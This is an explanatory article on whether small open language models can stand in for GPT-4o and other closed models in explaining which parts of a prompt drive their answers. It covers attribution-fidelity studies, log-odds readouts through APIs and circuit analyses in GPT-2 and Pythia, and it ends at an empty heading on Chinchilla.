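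The researchers report that stand-ins cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o by 90.5% on average. An earlier version of the study, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), gave 88.2%. The 90.5% average matches the results in which the best stand-in runs free on the user's own machine. If the user also pays for the stand-in, the saving is about 87% on average and 79% for the exam questions. The saving is smaller when the target model is cheap. For GPT-4o mini, the best paid stand-in cut the cost by about two thirds on film-review sentences and exam questions.

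Averaged over the tasks and methods, 98.9% of the stand-ins that passed the first check gave explanations at least 90% as accurate as the target's own. The rest averaged 89%. With LIME, the check also rejected about a fifth of the stand-ins that were good enough, but this does little harm because users can test several small models cheaply.

Liu and colleagues spent around $20,000 on queries to GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They have published the models' outputs for every altered input, so other researchers can test new stand-ins against the same outputs without paying for the queries again.

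### A rule that ignores the words

High accuracy scores like these don't guarantee that an explanation identifies the right words. Suppose GPT-4o calls a review positive and still calls it positive in 870 of 1,000 altered copies. A rule that always predicts "positive" would be right 87% of the time. If GPT-4o's own explanation is right 92% of the time, the smaller model's explanation needs only 82.8% accuracy to reach nine tenths of that, and the rule would exceed that threshold too.

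The same-answer check makes this problem worse because it guarantees that the stand-in gives GPT-4o's verdict on the full review. If the stand-in's verdict rarely changes when the review is perturbed, the linear model fitted to its answers will mostly predict that same verdict. The stand-in could then pass both checks even if the few changes in its verdict depended on different words from the changes in GPT-4o's.

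Liu and colleagues do not report how the constant rule would score. It would do badly where deletions often change the target's answer, so its score could vary a lot between tasks. Anyone could calculate the score from the published outputs.

The chemistry results suggest that how well a small model explains GPT-4o depends heavily on whether the two give the same answer. With Kernel SHAP, explanations from the smallest Qwen predicted 51.2% of GPT-4o's answers over all the chemistry questions and 73.4% on the questions where the two models agreed. GPT-4o's own explanations predicted 71.4% over all the questions. A model with half a billion parameters is unlikely to identify the words GPT-4o relies on in a chemistry problem better than GPT-4o's own explanations do. More likely, the agreed questions are easier to explain and most of the score comes from the small model giving the same answer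 as GPT-4o.

With LIME, the smallest Qwen's explanations still scored lower than GPT-4o's own. Qwen's scored 69.4% on the chemistry questions where the two models agreed, while GPT-4o's scored 80.4% on all the chemistry questions. GPT-4o's explanations may therefore contain information about the words that is missing from Qwen's, although the two scores again cover different sets of questions.

A better test would count only the accuracy an explanation adds beyond that of the constant rule, or compare the two models' attributions directly. Chlenski and colleagues compared them directly, using changes in log-odds, and found lower agreement.

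### Using the attributions to edit prompts

Liu and colleagues also tested the attributions on practical tasks. These tests are more informative than the accuracy scores, because a rule that always gives the same answer can't be used to choose which part of a prompt to delete.

In the first test, they shortened prompts for GPT-4o by removing worked examples, starting with the ones Kernel SHAP rated least important. They removed as many as they could while keeping at least 90% of GPT-4o's original performance. They repeated this 15 times on each of eight question sets, with different examples and test questions. The table shows the average share of examples removed.

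| How the examples to remove were chosen | Average share removed |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.9% |
| By the stand-in's attributions | 55.4% |
| By GPT-4o's own attributions | 60.5% |

Liu and colleagues report that the stand-in achieved 91.3% of the compression that GPT-4o's own attributions allowed, averaged over the eight sets (the earlier version of the study gives 91.7%). But random deletion achieved about 75% on the same measure, so the stand-in provided only about two thirds of the improvement over random deletion that GPT-4o's own attributions did. This is still useful, and the stand-in did better than two existing methods of prompt compression.

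In the second test, the researchers added "poisoned" examples to a prompt until GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 80%. They then removed every example with a negative attribution, which meant it seemed to push the model away from the right answer. On film-review sentences, accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the stand-in's attributions and 94.2% with GPT-4o's own, while random deletion brought it to 87.1%. On two sets of commonsense questions, accuracy with the stand-in's attributions reached 93.5% and 90.7%, both within a percentage point of the accuracy with GPT-4o's own.

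The small model was almost as good as GPT-4o at finding the poisoned example, even after allowing for chance. However, a poisoned example is likely to mislead many models in the same way, so a model that shares this weakness can find it without weighing ordinary words as GPT-4o does. That difference may not matter for cleaning up a prompt, but it does matter for explaining why GPT-4o gave a particular answer.

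### Questions that need more reasoning

Liu and colleagues warn that a small model may match a large one less well on tasks that require a lot of reasoning, such as complex symbolic logic. In their tests on exam questions, GPT-4o's own LIME explanations predicted 96.8% of its answers to altered world-history questions but only 80.4% of its answers to altered chemistry questions. They suggest that calculations make the answers more sensitive to small differences between models, while history questions depend more on general reading comprehension.

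Liu and colleagues' remedy is the fallback, which keeps the explanations accurate but reduces the savings. It is only partial because it applies only when the two models' answers differ. If a small model has memorized the answer to a chemistry problem and a large one calculates it, the answers match and the user gets the small model's explanation. Liu and colleagues also suggest training the small model further to match the large one, which would make it more like a trained copy.

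The procedure is also hard to apply to models that reason at length before answering. For reviews and exam questions, the researchers took the answer from the probabilities of the model's first token. If a model writes out its reasoning first, that token is no longer the answer. Each of the 1,000 altered copies would then need its own chain of reasoning, so the explanation would require much more computation.

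### Leaving out one sentence at a time

A simpler way to calculate attributions is to delete one part of the input and see how much less probable the model's original answer becomes. In symbols, the leave-one-out attribution of part sᵢ is:

log P(R | Q, C) − log P(R | Q, C without sᵢ)

Here R is the model's response, Q is the question and C is the text supplied with the question. In the film example, deleting "not" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.80 to 0.10, so its attribution is log 8, or about 2.1. Deleting "bad" lowers it to 0.40, for an attribution of log 2, or about 0.7. Kernel SHAP gave "bad" a slightly negative attribution for the same model and sentence. Two models' attributions are therefore comparable only if the same method produced them.

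In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) try to reduce the compute that leave-one-out attribution requires for large models. The large model writes the response, and a smaller one calculates how probable that response is with and without each sentence of the input. The smaller model doesn't have to produce the same answer itself, so the method can keep questions that the two models answer differently.

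Their main target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They used 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, where the answer depends on facts from several Wikipedia pages and some of the paragraphs are irrelevant. The sentence attributions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those of the large model, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. A model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.88.

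These correlations are better evidence of attribution fidelity than the accuracy scores in the GPT-4o study, because they compare the attributions themselves. But usually only a few sentences have much effect on the answer, and the rest have attributions near zero. Two models' attributions can therefore correlate strongly just because both models pick out the sentence that contains the answer, as most competent readers would. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found that AttriBoT's fast attributions matched the sentences people had marked as important more closely than they matched the large model's own attributions.

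AttriBoT combines the small model with two other ways to reduce computation. It reuses calculations for the text before the deleted part, and it can test whole paragraphs first, then examine only the important ones sentence by sentence. Together, the three methods made the attributions more than 300 times faster to calculate, with some loss of accuracy.

In another version, the small model only shortlists sentences, and the large model calculates their final attributions. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a shortlist of ten sentences included 85% of those that stood out in the large model's attributions. The average HotpotQA input had 41 sentences. This is a safer way to use a small model, since the final scores come from the large one and the main risk is that the shortlist misses an important sentence.

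Most of these results come from stand-ins in the same family as the target, with a similar design and training data. The results were somewhat worse when a 7-billion-parameter model from another company, Mistral, stood in for the large Llama. Studying GPT-4 is closer to that case, because GPT-4 has no smaller open-weight version trained on the same data.

GPT-2 could in principle score one of GPT-4's saved answers in this way, but the average HotpotQA input is 1,249 tokens, too long for GPT-2's context window. Checking GPT-2's attributions would also require GPT-4's probability for a fixed answer after each deletion, which most APIs do not provide.

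## Whether two models that agree rely on the same parts of the input

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of a model's most likely next tokens, which is enough to compare two models' attributions on questions with one-word answers. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta compared eleven models this way in 2026 and found that the models' answers matched better than their attributions did. Much of that difference disappears when the questions are grouped by correct answer.

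### Why an API can reveal log-odds

After its last layer, a language model has a final list of numbers, z, for the current position in the text. It also has a fixed list uₜ, of the same length, for each token t in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as z · uₜ. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total over the whole vocabulary. Taking logarithms gives:

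log P(t) = z · uₜ − C

C is the logarithm of that total. An outsider who sees only a few log-probabilities can't work out C, so the scores stay hidden. But C is the same for every token and cancels when one log-probability is subtracted from another:

log P(true) − log P(false) = z · (u_true − u_false) = z · v

The left side is the log-odds, which anyone can calculate from two numbers the API returns. The right side measures how far z extends along one direction, v, inside the model.

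Suppose z is (2, 1), the list for "true" is (1, 0.5) and the list for "false" is (0.2, 0.9). The scores are 2.5 and 1.3. If C is 3, the API returns log-probabilities of −0.5 and −1.7. The gap between "true" and "false" is 1.2 in both pairs.

Because the log-odds are a linear readout of z, the effect of a deletion is also simple to write down. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, the log-odds change by:

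Δℓ = Δz · v = |Δz| × |v| × cos θ

This change is the sentence's attribution. Here |Δz| is the size of the change inside the model, and θ is the angle between that change and v. Deleting a sentence can change z a lot without affecting the answer if the change is at right angles to v. We can measure each factor separately in an open-weight model, but only their product through the API.

In practice, the researchers added up the probabilities of nine ways to write each answer, such as "True" and "TRUE". This makes the log-odds only approximately linear in z, but they correlated strongly with the single-token log-odds.

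### Four measures of fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues measure agreement with r², the square of the correlation between two sets of numbers. It is 1 when one model's numbers are an exact linear function of the other's and 0 when there is no linear relation. They defined four kinds of fidelity:

| Measure | Numbers from the stand-in | Numbers from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction fidelity | Log-odds for each question | Log-odds for each question |
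| Attribution fidelity | Attribution of each deleted part | Attribution of each deleted part |
| Mechanistic fidelity | Internal response to each deletion, or attention to each part | The same internal signal |
| Cross-level fidelity | An internal signal | Attribution of each deleted part |

The first two need only log-probabilities. Mechanistic fidelity requires two open-weight models, and cross-level fidelity requires one, the stand-in.

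The r² measure ignores differences in scale, which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of an 8-billion-parameter Llama stay below 10. It also ignores the sign of the correlation, so two models with opposite attributions would score 1. In the study, though, attributions were typically positively correlated.

### The same answer for different reasons

In this invented example, two models read a three-sentence passage and answer the question "Can cars use the bridge?" Positive log-odds mean "true".

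| Version of the passage | Model A's log-odds | A's attribution | Model B's log-odds | B's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three sentences | 4.0 | | 4.0 | |
| Without "The bridge reopened to all traffic in May." | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| Without "About 9,000 cars cross it each day." | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Without "It dates from 1931." | 4.1 | −0.1 | 3.9 | 0.1 |

Models A and B give the same answer with the same confidence, but A relies on the sentence about the reopening and B on the one about the traffic count. Their attributions are negatively correlated, with an r² of only about 0.15. Someone who studied A to explain B would identify the wrong sentence.

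Deletion can also miss a sentence that matters. If either of the first two sentences were enough for a third model to reach its answer, deleting just one would barely change that answer. Both sentences would have attributions near zero, even though the answer depends on at least one of them being present.

### Eleven models and four benchmarks

The eleven models, which form 55 pairs, were four versions of Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, four Llama models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama themselves, so they could record the activations. They used APIs for the other six, including three Llamas whose weights are public but which they lacked the computing capacity to run. They did not test GPT-2 or the original GPT-4.

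The main benchmark was BoolQ, in which a model reads a passage and answers a true-or-false question about it. The researchers split 3,270 prompts into 27,516 segments, most of them single sentences, and deleted each segment in turn. The segments covered the instructions and the question as well as the passage.

The study also used three other benchmarks. WinoGrande has fill-in-the-blank questions with two options, ANLI has questions about whether a statement follows from a text, contradicts it or does neither, and RACE has reading questions with four options. For ANLI and RACE, the researchers compared the log-odds for every pair of answers using the RV coefficient, a generalization of r². RV and r² values are not directly comparable. The table shows medians over the 55 pairs of models.

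| Benchmark | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, deleting sentences | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| BoolQ, deleting single words | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| WinoGrande | 0.224 | 0.152 |
| ANLI, three rounds (RV) | 0.443 to 0.531 | 0.265 to 0.308 |
| RACE (RV) | 0.791 | 0.334 |

With sentence deletions on BoolQ, attribution fidelity was lower than prediction fidelity for all 55 pairs of models. It ranged from 0.031 to 0.826 and was highest between two 70-billion-parameter Llama models. The median was 0.404 for pairs with an open stand-in and a target behind an API.

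### A floor and a ceiling for the sentence scores

To interpret the 0.451, Chlenski and colleagues estimated how high the score could be if the models ignored the content of each sentence. They shuffled one model's attributions among segments that had the same role and position and came from questions with the same correct answer and the same answers from both models. The median r² was still 0.175. This agreement came from the question segment, because deleting any question weakens both models' answers. For passage sentences alone, the score was 0.404 before shuffling and 0.017 after. The models' agreement about the passages therefore depends mostly on the sentences' content.

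The score also has a ceiling, because a model behind an API can give slightly different results each time. The researchers ran every model five times. GPT-4o's attributions correlated at 0.953 between runs, and GPT-4.1's at 0.958. The product of the two, 0.913, is the highest r² this pair could reach on average. Every other pair had a higher ceiling, so random variation explains very little of the disagreement.

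A hosted model can also change over time. Gemini gave identical results in all five reruns, but these correlated at only 0.925 with its results from about two months earlier. A stand-in that passes a test may therefore need to be tested again later, even if the target model's name stays the same.

The floor of 0.175 applies only to sentences, so it is not a baseline for the word-level score of 0.168. The open models' median fell from 0.399 for sentences to 0.165 for words. These models give exactly the same results every time, so the drop is not noise. One possible reason for it is that deleting a single word often leaves the facts intact but makes the sentence ungrammatical, and models may differ in how they react to bad grammar. The study gives much less support to claims about which words a closed model relied on than to claims about which sentences it relied on.

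### How the correct answer raises prediction fidelity

Comparing 0.718 with 0.451 exaggerates how much more closely the models agree on answers than on attributions. A competent model gives mostly positive log-odds to questions whose answer is true and mostly negative log-odds to the rest. When the log-odds from two such models are plotted against each other, the questions form two clusters, one for each answer. A line fitted through both clusters has a high r² even if the models' confidence is barely related within each cluster.

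Attributions don't get this boost, because they are differences between log-odds for the same question, and the offset between the clusters cancels. The researchers therefore recalculated both scores on smaller groups of BoolQ questions:

| Questions | Prediction fidelity | Attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
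| True, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Separating the questions by correct answer nearly closes the gap. Keeping only the questions that both models get right reverses it, but part of the reversal comes from the selection. When the correct answer is true and both models get it right, all their log-odds are positive, so there is less variation to correlate. Chlenski and colleagues present these last two rows as a diagnostic to read alongside the full results.

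The attribution scores themselves therefore support the study's claim that models which agree on the answer "often disagree on why" better than the gap does. Even when both models are right, one model's attributions explain less than 60% of the variation in the other's.

Prediction fidelity is still useful for choosing a stand-in. Pairs with high prediction fidelity on all questions also tended to have high attribution fidelity (rank correlation 0.94).

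These tests also suggest that GPT-2 would be a poor stand-in on BoolQ. Versions of Qwen without instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, had log-odds near zero for both true and false questions at every size. The original GPT-2 wasn't instruction-tuned either. The smallest instruction-tuned Qwen also matched the other models poorly.

### Why attention agrees but explains little

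Each attention head weights earlier tokens, and the weights determine how much information it copies from each. Researchers have often treated a high weight as a sign that a token matters. Chlenski and colleagues averaged the weights from the last position over all heads and layers and compared the five open models. The median r² was 0.904, and even the smallest Qwen attended to much the same text as the others.

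An open model's average attention explained almost none of the variation in other models' attributions, with a median r² of 0.002. One reason is that attention weights can't be negative. A sentence that supports "true" and one that supports "false" can both receive high weights, even though deleting them moves the log-odds in opposite directions.

When the researchers ignored the sign and compared attention only with the size of an attribution, the score rose to 0.199. For passage sentences alone, it was 0.136. Attention therefore somewhat indicates how much a sentence matters, but it shows almost nothing about which answer the sentence favors.

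The result also depends on how the weights are combined. Rollout, which follows attention through successive layers, gave scores that were almost uncorrelated with the simple averages, although both were stable from model to model. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the weights of different heads as separate features and learns how to combine them to predict the effects of deletions. Its attributions are about as good as those from methods that need far more computation. So attention contains useful information about causes, but a plain average can lose it. Learning the right combination for a closed model would require access to that model's attention weights.

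In AttriBoT, the earlier work on leaving out one sentence at a time, small stand-ins matched the large model's attributions better than summed attention weights did. None of the other low-compute baselines that Liu, Kandpal and Raffel tested did better than the stand-ins for the same amount of computation.

### Changes of similar size in different directions

The formula for an attribution separates the size of the change inside a model from its direction relative to v. Across the open models, the median r² was 0.843 for the sizes but 0.201 for the directions. A deletion that caused a large change in one model usually did so in another, but the models often differed in how closely the change aligned with the choice between "true" and "false".

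Much of the agreement on size comes from the instructions. Deleting an instruction changes z a lot in every model but hardly affects the answer. Shuffling the sizes among segments with the same role and position still left an r² of 0.681. On passage sentences alone, agreement was 0.599 for size and 0.137 for direction.

The size of the change is still the most useful internal signal in the study for judging how much a passage sentence matters. Measured in an open model, it explained 42.5% of the variation in the size of another model's attributions, three times as much as average attention did. It can't show which answer the sentence supports.

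Chlenski and colleagues also applied the true-or-false readout after each layer, using 500 BoolQ prompts. The open models' attributions had little in common in the first half of the network. Their agreement rose sharply a little after the midpoint and reached about 0.40 at the last layer. Replacing v with a random direction still gave about 0.11 there, so roughly a quarter of the final agreement is not specific to true versus false.

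The researchers suggest that training pushes models to agree in the directions that determine likely outputs, but constrains the rest of their activations less. They contrast this with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models converge on a shared representation. Two models with low agreement in one direction could still be similar in a weaker sense, since they could organize the same information differently.

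### Qwen as a stand-in for GPT-4o

Results differ widely between prompts, which the averages don't show. To find out when one model can stand in for another, Chlenski and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen to explain GPT-4o on BoolQ. They compared which sentence in the passage had the largest effect on each model.

They ranked the prompts by how strongly Qwen's answer depended on one supporting sentence. In the bridge example, model A's dependence would be 3.5, because deleting the sentence about the reopening lowers its log-odds by that amount. A researcher can calculate this ranking from the stand-in without querying the closed model.

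For the top third of prompts, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential passage sentence 82% of the time. Picking a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time, and picking the one that shares the most content words with the question succeeded 63% of the time. Word overlap, which needs no language model, thus provides almost two thirds of Qwen's improvement over chance. For the other two thirds of prompts, Qwen succeeded 47% of the time.

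The pattern was similar for the other hosted models. Qwen identified their most influential sentence on 76–86% of its top third and 43–53% of the rest. On that third, two hosted models typically agreed with each other 78% of the time, so Qwen did about as well as a second hosted model would.

Qwen matched the hosted models' top sentence slightly less often on the third of prompts where it was most confident (57%) than on the rest (61%), so its confidence could not replace this ranking. A model can be confident without depending on any one sentence in the passage, for example when the question itself determines its answer.

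The method also works much better for "true" than for "false". On the high-ranked prompts, Qwen matched the hosted models' top sentence 80–90% of the time when it answered "true" and 53–68% of the time when it answered "false". One sentence in the passage often states a true answer, but a false answer may depend on something the passage never mentions, which deleting sentences can't reveal. Qwen answered "true" on more than four fifths of the top third of prompts.

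The stand-in is least useful for explaining mistakes it doesn't make itself. This is a problem because people often want an explanation when a model makes an unexpected error. When a hosted model was wrong and Qwen gave the same wrong answer, the two models' top sentences matched on 66–80% of the high-ranked prompts. When the hosted model was wrong but Qwen was right, they matched on only 40–49%, no better than on low-ranked prompts.

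Chlenski and colleagues disclose that language models wrote most of the appendices containing this case study and the robustness checks, and that people then checked and edited the text. They have published their code and results, so other researchers can repeat the calculations.

### How this fits with "over 90% fidelity"

Liu and colleagues found that small models' explanations of GPT-4o were over 90% as accurate as GPT-4o's own. This is compatible with the median attribution fidelity of 0.404 between open and closed models, because the two studies used "fidelity" to mean different things.

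| | Liu and colleagues | Chlenski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The explanation's predictions with the target's answers | The two models' attributions |
| Deletions | Random sets of parts | One sentence or word at a time |
| Inputs | Mainly those where both models give the same answer | All those with usable log-probabilities |
| Perfect score | As accurate as the target's own explanation | An exact linear relation |
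| Practical question | Can the explanation predict the target's answers? | Do the same parts have the same effects? |

The bridge example shows how far these measures can diverge. Both models' log-odds stay above zero in all four versions of the passage, so both always answer "true". An explanation that correctly predicts model A's answers will also predict all of model B's, even though the models depend on different sentences.

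Judging from Liu and colleagues' results on film-review sentences, a rule that ignored the words and always gave the same answer would match roughly 74% of GPT-4o's answers and 87% of GPT-4o mini's. The smallest Qwen's LIME explanations predicted its own answers with 98.8% accuracy, so it probably gave nearly the same answer every time. Without the filter for matching answers, those explanations predicted only 26% of GPT-4o's answers and 13% of GPT-4o mini's, so a rule that always gave the opposite answer would be right about as often as they were wrong. The resulting 87% for GPT-4o mini is not far below the 91% scored by explanations from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen.

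The different samples also explain some of the gap. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only the questions that both models answered correctly, median attribution fidelity for open and closed pairs rose from 0.404 to 0.531, still far below 1.

Liu and colleagues' success at shortening prompts fits both sets of results. The stand-in can identify which worked example to remove if it ranks the examples roughly as GPT-4o would, even if it doesn't reproduce the size of every effect.

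AttriBoT's results are harder to reconcile because it compared attributions directly. Its correlations of 0.94 and 0.88 become 0.88 and 0.77 when squared, still far above 0.451. The shared model family probably explains only a little of the gap, since Chlenski and colleagues' median on BoolQ was 0.489 within families and 0.439 between them.

The task may matter more. In AttriBoT, answers usually depended on a few sentences of the text. BoolQ prompts where one sentence strongly supports Qwen's answer are similar. On those prompts, the r² between Qwen and GPT-4o for passage sentences was 0.57, compared with 0.14 on the rest.

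*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a single-author preprint, found similar disagreements outside language models. Across 24 datasets, models with identical predictions could have very different attributions. Attributions agreed strongly between models of the same type and less between, for example, decision trees and linear models. The paper shows that matching answers alone don't establish that two models rely on the same parts of the input, but it doesn't show how similar two language models should be.

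### What researchers can test through an API

All of these fidelity scores come from tasks with a short list of possible answers. A conversation or an essay has no obvious pair of tokens from which to calculate log-odds. Chlenski and colleagues expect that researchers would need new ways to score open-ended text, and that APIs would omit more of the required log-probabilities.

Even on BoolQ, an API can leave out one of the answers, because the hosted models returned only the 19 most likely tokens. When a model gave "true" nearly all of the probability, every form of "false" could be missing. The researchers excluded those cases. This typically left usable results for 75% of the segments in pairs that included GPT-4.1, and the excluded segments were those on which a hosted model was most confident.

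Deleting parts of the input can produce unnatural text, which also limits the conclusions. In another experiment, the researchers instead tested ten rewritten versions of the instructions on 400 ANLI questions. The new instructions made the models' answers more alike, raising average prediction fidelity from 0.385 to 0.480, but the changes in the models' log-odds were only weakly correlated (average r² = 0.092). Low agreement on the effects of a change is therefore not unique to deletion, though neither experiment identifies a circuit.

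Chlenski and colleagues excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because those models expose no log-probabilities. This is no longer entirely true of GPT-5. Tests in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, obtained some log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning turned off, although developers in another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, report that OpenAI's reasoning models have not provided them since o1-preview.

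Access in those tests was unreliable. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives for each token, while GPT-5.2 returned an error when a developer asked for two. Another developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but an error from its smaller version. These are users' reports, not official documentation, but they suggest that researchers could now measure attribution fidelity for at least some GPT-5 models. The results would apply only to answers given without reasoning.

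## Whether circuits found in small models recur in larger ones

Deleting sentences reveals which parts of a text a model relied on, but not what it did with them. To find that out, researchers look for circuits. One of the best-known circuits in any language model comes from the smallest GPT-2, and it can help explain GPT-4 only if larger models do the same task in a similar way. So far, researchers have found the same types of component in models of many sizes, and sometimes the same overall algorithm, but not the same connections between components.

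### Choosing between two names

A good language model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mary is the indirect object, so researchers call this task indirect object identification. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, chose the task because a simple rule solves it: find the names, discard any name that appears twice and output the one that is left.

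GPT-2 does the task well. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, it gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The log-odds averaged 3.56, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### How patching works

To find the components responsible, researchers use activation patching, which replaces part of a model's activations with activations from a different text. For the sentence about Mary and John, the steps are:

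1. Run the model on the sentence and record the log-odds of "Mary" over "John".
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ruth gave a drink to", and save the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but overwrite one attention head's output with its saved output.
4. Compare the new log-odds with the first ones.

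No name repeats in the second sentence, so the saved output lacks the information the model needs to choose. If the log-odds fall sharply, the head was carrying some of that information.

A head can affect the answer directly or by changing what a later head does, and activation patching doesn't separate the two. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which overwrites a head's output only where it is sent to one chosen destination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the log-odds are normally 3.5 and that overwriting head A's output everywhere lowers them to 1.0. If overwriting only what A sends straight to the output changes nothing, but overwriting only what A sends to head B lowers the log-odds to 1.0, then A affects the answer through B.

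The researchers worked backwards from the output. They found the heads that affect the answer directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on.

### Twenty-six heads of seven kinds

The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. The table describes what each kind does in the example.

| Kind of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Name mover | Attends to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copies it to the output |
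| Negative name mover | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | Copies the name if the regular name movers are disabled |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Duplicate token | Attends from the second "John" to the first and signals the repetition |
| Previous token | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
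| Induction | Uses that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |

Wang and colleagues tested these roles separately. For example, they checked whether the three name movers copy names by calculating what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the head's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

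Induction heads occur in many language models. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", an induction head attends to "Dalloway" and makes it a more likely next token. It relies on a previous-token head, which has already marked "Dalloway" as the token that followed "Mrs". In the circuit for names, the output of induction heads instead signals the position of the first "John", and the S-inhibition heads pass this signal on. Finding an induction head in a larger model therefore doesn't show what the model uses it for.

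### How much the circuit explains

A proposed circuit might leave out important components or include useless ones, so Wang and colleagues tested theirs against three criteria. For these tests, they ablated heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with three different names. Averaging over ordinary sentences from the task would have preserved the information that a name had appeared twice, which helps with the task.

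A circuit is faithful if it does the task about as well as the whole model. With all the other heads ablated, the 26 heads produced average log-odds of 3.10, or 87% of the whole model's 3.56.

Completeness means that the circuit includes everything the model uses. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough. A circuit with only one of them would be faithful, but disabling that route would ruin the circuit and leave the model unharmed. The researchers therefore ablated the same set of heads, K, in the circuit C and in the full model M, and compared the resulting log-odds, F:

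incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing a random set of heads, or a whole class of them, from both the circuit and the full model left only a small gap between the two. But for the worst sets found by search, the gap was 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's original log-odds. The circuit therefore leaves out components that can largely compensate when parts of the circuit are removed.

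Minimality means that every head in the circuit matters. Removing each one changed the log-odds by at least 1% of the original value once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

The backup name movers show why completeness is hard to achieve. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the log-odds fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers was more faithful than the full one, with log-odds within 0.1 of the whole model's, but it was easier to prove incomplete. This is a reason for caution about the many later studies that judge circuits mainly by faithfulness.

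The circuit also omits the neurons, which the researchers left running. When they disabled all the neurons after the first layer, GPT-2 could no longer do the task.

One member of the team later tested the circuit with a stricter method called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies the replacement should make no difference. A full explanation would leave the log-odds unchanged. The average log-odds fell to about 50% of the original when the test allowed the neurons to act along the circuit's paths, with wide variation between sentences. When the test preserved only the direct interactions between heads in the circuit, the average fell to 22%.

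The circuit did lead to a correct prediction. If GPT-2 picks the name that isn't repeated, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the text, and GPT-2's error rate rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the increase. They concede that they could have found such examples without the circuit, but the result still supports their account of the rule GPT-2 follows.

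### Components, algorithms and wiring

Saying that this circuit recurs in a larger model could mean that the larger model has the same types of component, such as name movers and induction heads. It could also mean that the larger model combines them into the same algorithm, which detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other. Or it could mean that corresponding heads are in corresponding places, with the same connections between them.

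In a preliminary look at the next size of GPT-2, which has 355 million parameters, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affected the answer. But some of those heads didn't attend to either name, which suggests that this model does something more complicated than the smallest one.

Even within one model, the circuit for a task can change with the task's wording. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for different versions of the same task, measuring overlap as the fraction of connections in either circuit that appear in both. The average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's circuit for one version recovered only 39% of the model's performance on another version, while that version's own circuit recovered 93%. It would be unreasonable to expect circuits in GPT-2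 and GPT-4 to match more closely.

### Pythia: the same algorithm at several sizes

The most encouraging early evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on the same data at many sizes. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced circuits in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI had saved 154 versions of each model during training, so the researchers could also watch the circuits form.

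The researchers used four tasks that even small models can do: choosing between two names, choosing the right pronoun, completing a year so that a war ends after it starts, and matching a verb to its subject, as in "The keys on the cabinet are". For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

The same types of component appeared in models of different sizes, at similar points in training. Name-mover heads, for instance, formed after the models had been trained on between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance held steady.

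To test whether the algorithm also stayed the same, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the 160-million-parameter model chooses between names, then measured how much of each step in the other models went through the expected types of attention head. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This was true of every model up to 2.8 billion parameters, throughout training once the circuit had formed.

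The circuits still differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model's circuit had no duplicate-token heads, while the larger models' circuits did. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9. Heads that lower the score of names already in the text hurt GPT-2's performance on this task but helped Pythia's, because in Pythia they mostly lowered the score of the wrong name.

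This is good evidence that the same algorithm can recur in a much larger model, since the biggest of these models has about 23 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2. But all the Pythia models share a design and training data, which makes similar solutions more likely. The tasks were also simple enough for small models to do, and Tigges and colleagues point out that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

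### Chinchilla: a skill the small models lacked

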